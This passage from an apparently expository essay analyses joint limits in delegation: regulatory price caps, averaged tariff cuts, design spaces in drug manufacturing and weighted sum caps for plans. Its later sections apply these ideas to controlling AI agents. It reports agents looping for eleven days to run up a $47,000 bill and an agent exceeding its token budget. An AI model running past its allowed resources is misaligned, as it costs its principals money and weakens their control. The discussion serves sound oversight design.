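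AlixPartners' *Economic Analysis of Ofcom's Leased Lines Charge Control* (2012) objects that putting many services of BT (formerly British Telecom) under one cap would let the company cut prices where it had rivals and recover the money from other customers. AlixPartners wrote the report for an association of BT's competitors, who had an interest in its conclusion. But BT had made most of its earlier price cuts for business customers and heavy residential users, the groups for which it faced competition.

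A company that does this wants the wrong relative prices as well as too high an average. A limit on the total cannot stop it from favouring some customers over others, so regulators add limits on individual prices. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, capped a group of BT's charges together until March 2014, with a separate "safeguard cap" on certain services within the group. In the example above, a safeguard cap of 1.05 on the service without competition would let the company recover only half the cost of its price cut.

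The AER caps each price separately for services whose costs it can trace to particular customers, such as street lighting for local councils. This also stops companies from making councils pay for price cuts elsewhere.

### An average cut in farm tariffs

The Uruguay Round was a series of trade talks under GATT, the agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. GATT's *Modalities for the Establishment of Specific Binding Commitments Under the Reform Programme* (1993) sets out the round's formula for cutting farm tariffs. Developed countries had to cut them by 36% on average over six years from 1995, and by at least 15% on each tariff line, or product category. Developing countries could make cuts two-thirds as large, 24% and 10%, and take up to ten years. The least developed countries did not have to cut tariffs.

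Each government knew best which of its own farmers would resist tariff cuts most. Because the requirement applied to the average cut, a government could cut tariffs less on those farmers' products if it cut more on others. For example, if it cut 30% of its tariff lines by only 15%, it had to cut the rest by an average of 45% to reach the required average of 36%.

Governments used this freedom to different degrees. Canada, Japan and the United States each made only the minimum cut on about 30% of their tariff lines. Australia cut 98% of its lines by more than the minimum, and the European Union cut every tariff by at least 20%. The smallest cuts tended to be on products that face a much higher tariff above a quota than within it, such as Canadian poultry and dairy goods.

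A joint limit is meant to allow this kind of trade-off, but the weights favoured cuts where they mattered least. The formula averaged percentage cuts and counted every tariff line equally. Taking one percentage point off a 4% tariff is a 25% cut, while taking one point off a 200% tariff is only a 0.5% cut, so the first counted fifty times as much.

Suppose a government has just these two tariffs. It can cut the higher one by 15%, to 170%, and the lower one by 57%, to 1.7%. The average cut is 36%, as the formula requires, but the average tariff falls by only about 16%, from 102% to 86%. Similarly, a government that abolished a quarter of its tariffs could cut all the others by the minimum. If the abolished tariffs were already low, it would give up little protection.

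The 15% minimum stopped governments from exempting any product, but it too was a percentage of the starting tariff. Some starting tariffs were extremely high because governments had just converted import quotas and other barriers into tariffs. According to the US agriculture department's Economic Research Service, tariffs on imports above a quota averaged 128%, slightly more than twice the overall average. The Service judged them too high for any imports to enter beyond the guaranteed minimum. If a 150% tariff is enough to keep a product out, a 15% cut from 200% to 170% lets in no more imports.

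Just Food, a trade news site, reports that the OECD found that the Round had a limited effect on farm trade. Farm tariff ceilings still averaged more than 40%, compared with 4% for manufactured goods. The averaging formula is only part of the reason, since a uniform 36% cut would still have left a 100% tariff at 64%.

GATT's text also contains two limits that avoid these problems with percentages. The first limit required governments to cut the total value of domestic farm support, apart from exempt categories, by 20%. They could still favour particular products, but cutting a dollar of support counted the same for every product. The second required them to offer low-tariff access for products with no significant imports, for a quantity equal to 3% of domestic consumption, rising to 5%. A high starting tariff did not weaken this minimum, because it applied to the quantity of imports.

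### A maximum price for each quantity

A joint limit can also apply to two terms of the same contract. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies an organisation whose division buys goods from a supplier. The division knows what the goods are worth but is too willing to spend the organisation's money. It offers the supplier a menu of quantities and prices, and the supplier, who knows its own costs, chooses from the menu. The organisation cannot take part in the negotiation, but it can restrict what the division offers.

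If q is the quantity and t the total price, the payoffs are

division: bq − t

organisation: v(b)q − t,

where b is what a unit is worth to the division and v(b), which is never higher, is what it is worth to the organisation.

The organisation and the division both want to buy any given expected quantity as cheaply as possible, and they disagree only about how much to buy. The organisation should therefore limit the amount and leave the details to the division, much as it would with a sum cap. Thereze and Vaidya prove this under the common condition that (1 − F)/f falls as b rises, where F is the probability that the value is at most b and f is its density. The best rule lets the division offer its preferred menu when b is below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the division must offer the menu it would have chosen at the cutoff.

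As with a cap on one decision, the best cutoff equals the organisation's expected value of a unit, given that the cutoff binds. If b is uniform between 0 and 1 and the organisation values each unit at three-quarters of b, the cutoff is 0.6.

To enforce this rule directly, the organisation would have to inspect whole menus. It can often set a maximum total price for each quantity instead and let the division offer any terms within these limits. Suppose that q units cost the supplier sq² to produce, where s is uniform between 0.5 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.6, the limits are:

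| Quantity | Maximum total price | Maximum price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Above 0.6, the maximum total price stays at 0.24.

If a unit is worth 0.9 to the division, it would like to buy 0.9 units from the cheapest supplier for 0.54, or 0.3 units from the most expensive for 0.09. Under the limits, it buys 0.6 units for 0.24 or 0.2 units for 0.04. On average, the organisation's payoff is about 8% higher than under full discretion, which is nearly two-thirds of the gain it would get if it knew b and could design the menu itself. Separate limits of 0.6 on the quantity and 0.24 on the price would still let the division buy 0.3 units for 0.09, which the joint limit rules out.

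The division may be able to get around the price limits by removing the middle quantities from its menu. Suppliers who would have chosen those quantities must then choose larger or smaller ones. If enough of these suppliers have low costs, most choose larger ones, and the division buys more on average without exceeding any limit.

Thereze and Vaidya show that this does not benefit the organisation if the density of suppliers' costs is increasing, so that expensive suppliers are more common than cheap ones. The uniform costs in the example are the borderline case, and the limits still work there. When cheap suppliers are more common, the organisation may have to restrict the menus themselves, for instance by capping expected spending under each menu. Thereze and Vaidya do not test these theoretical results on actual purchases.

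### Joint limits for technical reasons

Drug manufacturers also work within joint limits, but mainly because the settings of a manufacturing process affect one another. The relevant guideline is Q8(R2) from ICH, a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, also publishes it. The guideline uses "design space" to mean the combinations of materials and process settings that a company has shown to give a product of reliable quality.

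Process Development Forum quotes the full definition, which refers to the "combination and interaction" of these inputs. The company proposes the design space, and the regulator decides whether to approve it. The company can then change its settings within the space without asking again, but it normally needs new approval to go outside it. For example, a design space can let the company adjust the amount of an inactive ingredient to suit the particle size of the material it receives.

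A company could also find a safe range for each setting by varying it while holding the others fixed. ICH calls these proven acceptable ranges. It states that a combination of such ranges is not a design space in its answers to common questions, reprinted in *Q. Is the minimal approach accepted by regulators?* (2016).

A simple heating step shows why. Suppose one extra degree has the same effect on the product as one extra minute, and the product is sound as long as the sum of the two deviations from target is between −10 and 10. If the company tests one setting at a time, it will find that the temperature can be off by 10 degrees and the time by 10 minutes. But if both are 10 too high, the sum is 20 and the batch fails. A quarter of the combinations within the two ranges fail. A batch heated 15 degrees above target for 15 minutes less than target is sound, although both settings are outside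 their ranges.

This limit would apply even to a company that shared all of the regulator's aims. In the running example, by contrast, the two decisions did not affect each other, and the principal linked them only because of the agent's bias.

These two reasons can require very different shapes. The limit on the heating step is a little like a sum cap, but its weights measure each setting's effect on the product, and it has a floor as well as a ceiling. If two ingredients must stay in proportion, the safe combinations form a band in which both amounts rise together. A sum cap would let an agent raise one amount by lowering the other, which would spoil the product.

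Technical limits and sum caps also require different evidence. Engineers can find a technical limit by experiment, without knowing who will run the process or what that person wants. The right sum cap depends on the agent's bias and on how likely each state is, which such experiments don't measure. If the agent lost his bias, the principal should remove the sum cap but keep the limit on the heating step.

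## Choosing joint tolerance limits for a plan with many parameters

An approved plan usually sets many numbers, such as budgets, dates, quantities and quality targets. The principal approves the plan, and the agent, who may be a contractor, an employee or an automated system, carries it out. The agent will meet unforeseen circumstances and may change some of the numbers without asking again. The permitted set is every combination of values within the plan's tolerances. Most plans give each parameter its own band, say 5% either way, which makes the permitted set a box.

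### Why separate bands mislead

Suppose a plan's result is the product of ten factors, and each has a tolerance band of 5% either side of its target. If all ten are 5% high, the result is 63% too high, because 1.05^10 is about 1.63. To keep the result from rising more than 10% using only separate bands, the principal would have to limit each factor to just under 1%. Such bands would also reject harmless changes. If one factor is 8% high and the other nine are on target, the result is within the 10% limit, but the executor has exceeded even the 5% band.

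Independent errors would rarely produce a combined error of 63%. If each factor were equally likely to be anywhere within 5% of its target, high and low values would mostly cancel, and the result would typically be about 9% off. But a biased executor shifts every factor the way it prefers, so the errors don't cancel. Adding 3% to each factor raises the result by 34% while keeping every factor within its band.

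The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a cap on the product limits the sum of those logarithms. The executor can use the whole 10% on one factor or about 1% on each of ten. This cap is a technical limit, like a drug's design space. The principal needs a second joint limit, with different weights, to correct for the executor's bias.

### A procedure for setting the limits

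The following steps are an inference from the theory. None of the papers proposes or tests them as a method.

1. Decide what the executor may never trade, such as legal limits, safety margins and the technical limit on the result. These become hard bounds. Under a sum cap alone, a large enough saving elsewhere would entitle him to break them.
2. Express the other deviations in common units of loss. The principal can ask herself what cost overrun would hurt her as much as a day's delay. She should also check that doubling a deviation roughly quadruples the harm, since the formulas assume squared losses. If the harm jumps at some point, as it does when a delivery misses a ship, that point is a hard bound.
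3. Estimate the executor's bias in each parameter and use the biases as weights. Records of earlier jobs help here, if the principal can compare what he chose when he was free to choose with what she would have chosen knowing the facts.
4. Check how far the circumstances behind the parameters move together, because the executor can trade only when they differ.
5. Set the cap at the weighted total the principal expects to want when the cap binds. She can start from the average total she wanted in past jobs, drop the jobs in which the executor would have stayed below it, take the average of the rest, and repeat until the figure settles.
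6. Add an outer bound on each parameter, loose enough to leave room for trades. The largest deviation she could ever want is a natural choice.
7. Test the limits on simulated jobs, including some in which everything goes wrong at once, and compare the results with those under separate limits.

The third step is the hardest because the principal must know what she would have wanted. If she reviews only the jobs that went badly, she will probably overestimate the bias and set the cap too low.

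### An example with three parameters

In this made-up example, a project's plan fixes its cost, duration and share of defective items. One point of deviation means $10,000 of extra cost, one extra day, or 0.1 percentage points more defects, and each of these harms the principal equally. Her loss is the sum of the squared differences, in points, between the actual deviations and those she would choose if she knew the circumstances.

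Her preferred deviation in each parameter is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 points, and the three are independent. The executor always wants 4 points more than she does in cost, 4 more in duration and 2 more in defects. If she gives the executor full discretion, she loses 4² + 4² + 2² = 36. If she instead fixes every deviation at its mean of 6, she also loses 36 on average.

The best separate caps are 8 points for cost, 8 for duration and 10 for defects, and they reduce her average loss to 20.9. For a sum cap, the biases of 4, 4 and 2 give weights of 2, 2 and 1:

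2 × cost + 2 × duration + defects ≤ 31.

The weighted total she wants averages 30. The best cap is slightly higher because it does not bind in the easiest 5% of jobs. With this cap, her average loss is 11.3, a little over half her loss under separate caps.

Most of this gain comes from jobs with one large problem. Suppose materials become so expensive that she would accept 12 extra points of cost, but nothing justifies a delay or more defects. The executor wants 16 points of cost, 4 of delay and 2 of defects. Under separate caps he takes 8, 4 and 2, and she loses 36. Under the sum cap he takes about 13.6, 1.6 and 0.8, and she loses 5.4.

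The table adds two versions with outer bounds of 12 points on each parameter. The last column shows the outcome if the principal has completely misjudged the executor. In this case, no deviation is justified, and he chooses the permitted combination that harms her most, without improving on the plan for any parameter.

| Rule | Average loss, independent circumstances | Average loss, circumstances always equal | Loss in the worst job | Loss from a misjudged executor |
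|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caps of 8, 8 and 10 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 36 | 228 |
| Sum cap of 31 | 11.3 | 26.5 | 93 | 961 |
| Sum cap of 31, at most 12 each | 11.3 | 26.5 | 93 | 234 |
| Sum cap of 42, at most 12 each | 18.3 | 21.6 | 36 | 297 |

The sum cap alone allows 31 points of defects, because defects have the smallest weight. The outer bounds rule this out and barely change her average loss, though they hurt her slightly in some jobs. In the example with expensive materials, the executor can take only 12 points of cost, so he uses some of the remaining allowance for delay and defects, and her loss rises from 5.4 to 9.8.

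The outer bounds do not help in the worst job, in which she would accept 12 points on every parameter. The executor must then settle for about 5.6, 5.6 and 8.8. To improve this result, she has to loosen the sum cap. A sum cap of 42 leaves him with exactly 8, 8 and 10, as the separate caps would, and she never loses more than 36.

Which rule is best on average depends on how often the circumstances move together. Suppose a common cause makes all three equal in some jobs, and they are independent in the rest. The share of jobs with a common cause then equals the correlation between any two parameters. Of these rules, the sum cap of 31 is best until that share reaches nearly 60%, the looser combination is best from there to nearly 80%, and separate caps are best beyond that.

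A set with a curved boundary might do better than any of these. But an executor can check a weighted sum with a pocket calculator, and in this example most of the gain comes from allowing trades at all.

### When the bias is uncertain

To choose a cap, the principal needs to know which way the executor leans. If the executor in the example wants 4, 4 and 2 points less than she does, the cap of 31 rarely binds and she loses about 36. With a fixed weighted total of 30, she would lose 12 on average whichever way he leans, as long as his biases stay in the ratio 2:2:1. But few principals would make an executor use all 30 points on an easy job. If she doesn't know which way he leans, it may be better to supervise a few jobs closely first.

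Uncertainty about the size of the bias is easier to deal with. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply permitted sets to AI agents whose preferences the user does not know. They suggest reading a cap as a limit on an agent's spending, use of tools or authority. For one decision with squared losses, and with the principal's ideal action uniform between 0 and 1, the best cap is

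1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias),

provided that no possible bias is larger than the cap itself. Uncertainty therefore tightens the cap just as a larger average bias would. In the project example, if the executor's bias in cost is equally likely to be 2 or 6 points instead of certainly 4, the separate cap on cost falls from 8 to about 7.5.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that the principal cannot improve on this single cap by offering several permitted sets and letting the agent choose one according to its bias. The principal wants more biased agents to take the tighter limits, but those agents have more to gain from the looser ones. The paper is preliminary, and it does not address the shape of a joint limit because its delegation model has only one decision.

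A principal who enters a new field may have no records to base estimates on. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a single decision in this situation. The principal tries to keep her regret, which is roughly how much worse she does than she could have done, small in every state. The best rule permits a default action and, separated from it by a gap, a range of actions whose ends she draws at random beforehand. An approved plan could serve as the default. The executor would then keep to the planned value unless circumstances justified a substantial change, and small adjustments would not be allowed.

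### Wrong weights and missing parameters

If the principal uses the weights w and the true biases are β, the loss that remains after even the best cut is

Σβ² − (Σwβ)²/Σw².

In the project example, equal weights leave a loss of 2.7 whenever the cap binds, which is tolerable compared with an average loss of 11.3. Giving a weight the wrong sign leaves a much larger loss. If the executor is a perfectionist who wants 2 points fewer defects than the principal does, but the principal keeps the weights of 2, 2 and 1, the remaining loss is 14.2. Rough estimates of the weights' sizes may be good enough, but the principal should be sure of their signs.

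A parameter that she leaves out has a weight of zero. If she forgets to include duration, the executor adds his full 4 extra days, and she loses 16 in every job. She may lose more if the parameters affect each other. A contractor who has used up his allowance for cost might save money by skipping documentation or overworking his staff, and neither would appear in the weighted sum.

The simplest protection is a default rule that any parameter the limits do not mention stays as planned unless the principal agrees to change it. She must be able to observe such changes, or the rule only shifts them to parameters she does not observe. Occasional checks of unlisted parameters would also show whether the list needs extending.

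### When everything gets worse at once

The executor in the example most needs latitude on the worst job. A fuel shortage, for instance, can raise costs, cause delays and force him to use poorer materials. The principal may not see this risk in the records, because circumstances can be independent in ordinary years but correlated in a crisis.

The same problem affects limits on automated workflows. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) derives a policy for the parts of a workflow from one quality requirement for the whole. Its formula has one multiplier shared by all the parts and a maximum for each part, rather like a joint cap with outer bounds. The analysis assumes that the parts fail independently, and the paper acknowledges that a shared hidden cause of failure would weaken the analysis.

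Besides loosening the cap, the principal can let the executor ask for a new approval when several parameters must deviate far from the plan at once. This works if she can check the facts herself. If she simply believes him, a biased executor will ask too often. A cause that affects several parameters, such as a fuel shortage, is usually easier to verify than the details of one item, so the requests she most needs to hear may also be the easiest to judge.

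### Limits that automated agents have now

Limits on AI agents are mostly designed to stop runaway spending. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two research agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes a contract that gives an agent a separate budget for each resource, such as computing time, web searches and tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Exceeding any one budget ends the run, so the permitted set is a box. An agent cannot use fewer tokens in exchange for more searches.

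Ye and Tan use a joint limit when one agent passes work to others. For each resource, the budgets the agents receive for their parts must add up to no more than the original budget, and whatever one agent leaves unused returns to a common pool. This limit is meant to conserve the resource, and its weights do not depend on anyone's bias.

In an experiment with 70 programming problems, agents under a contract used 90% fewer tokens than agents without one. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% for agents without a contract, but the difference was not statistically significant. The contract also cut the permitted revision rounds from six to three, so the experiment does not show how many tokens the token budget saved by itself.

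In a second experiment, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. The system can count tokens only after a call to the model ends, so a single call can exceed the budget. A principal who can check only between steps should therefore set any cap below the level she can tolerate, by as much as one step might overshoot.

Agents that share one allowance can also spend it twice if each keeps its own copy of the amount. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses this with exclusive credit, which an agent gives up by passing it on. This credit can cover several resources. A sum cap shared by several executors would need a similar ledger.

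### Parts run by different executors

A sum cap works because one executor bears both sides of each trade-off. If different people control cost and duration and each cares only about his own part, whoever acts first can use up the allowance and has no reason to leave any for the other.

The principal can avoid this by making each executor's range depend only on what the other one reports. Gan, Hu and Weng (2022), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, study a headquarters with two divisions. Each division manager knows what suits his own division and wants nothing else, while headquarters also wants the two actions to be close together. If s₁ and s₂ are the actions that suit the divisions, headquarters loses

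λ₀(a₁ − a₂)² + λ₁(a₁ − s₁)² + λ₂(a₂ − s₂)²,

where λ₀ is the importance of coordination and λ₁ and λ₂ are the importance of each division's own needs. Both managers report, and each then chooses from a range that depends on the other's report. A manager cannot change his own range by lying, so he has no reason to lie, whatever the other does.

Gan and colleagues find the best ranges in two steps. They first find each manager's best range as if the other manager were free to do what he wants. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and all three weights are equal, a manager whose colleague reports r would get the range from 2r/3 to (2r + 1)/3.

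These ranges restrict the managers too much when their needs differ widely. Suppose the first manager wants 0 and the second wants 0.9. The first would have to choose at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.33, so the first manager's choice would end up higher than the second's. With each weight set to 1, headquarters would lose 0.75, only slightly less than the 0.81 it would lose under full discretion.

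The second step corrects this by limiting how far the ranges can shift. In this example, each manager's lower limit must be 0.4 or less, and the upper limit must be 0.6 or more. The managers then choose 0.4 and 0.6, and headquarters loses 0.29, close to the 0.27 it would lose if it knew both needs and chose the actions itself.

If coordination becomes more important, both ranges narrow. If one division's own needs become more important, its manager gets a wider range and his colleague gets a narrower one, because one of them still has to adapt to the other. The same method covers a shared budget, where a higher action by one executor makes the principal want a lower one from the other. To apply it, she only has to measure one of the two actions in the opposite direction.

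The result for these ranges assumes that the needs of the two divisions are independent and have log-concave densities. Gan and colleagues consider only two executors, although they expect the method to extend to more. They also exclude lotteries, and rules under which honesty is best for one manager only if the other is honest too. If the managers report first and then choose from their ranges, both can sometimes gain by coordinating their lies. Headquarters can prevent this by taking the reports and setting both actions itself, using the same ranges.
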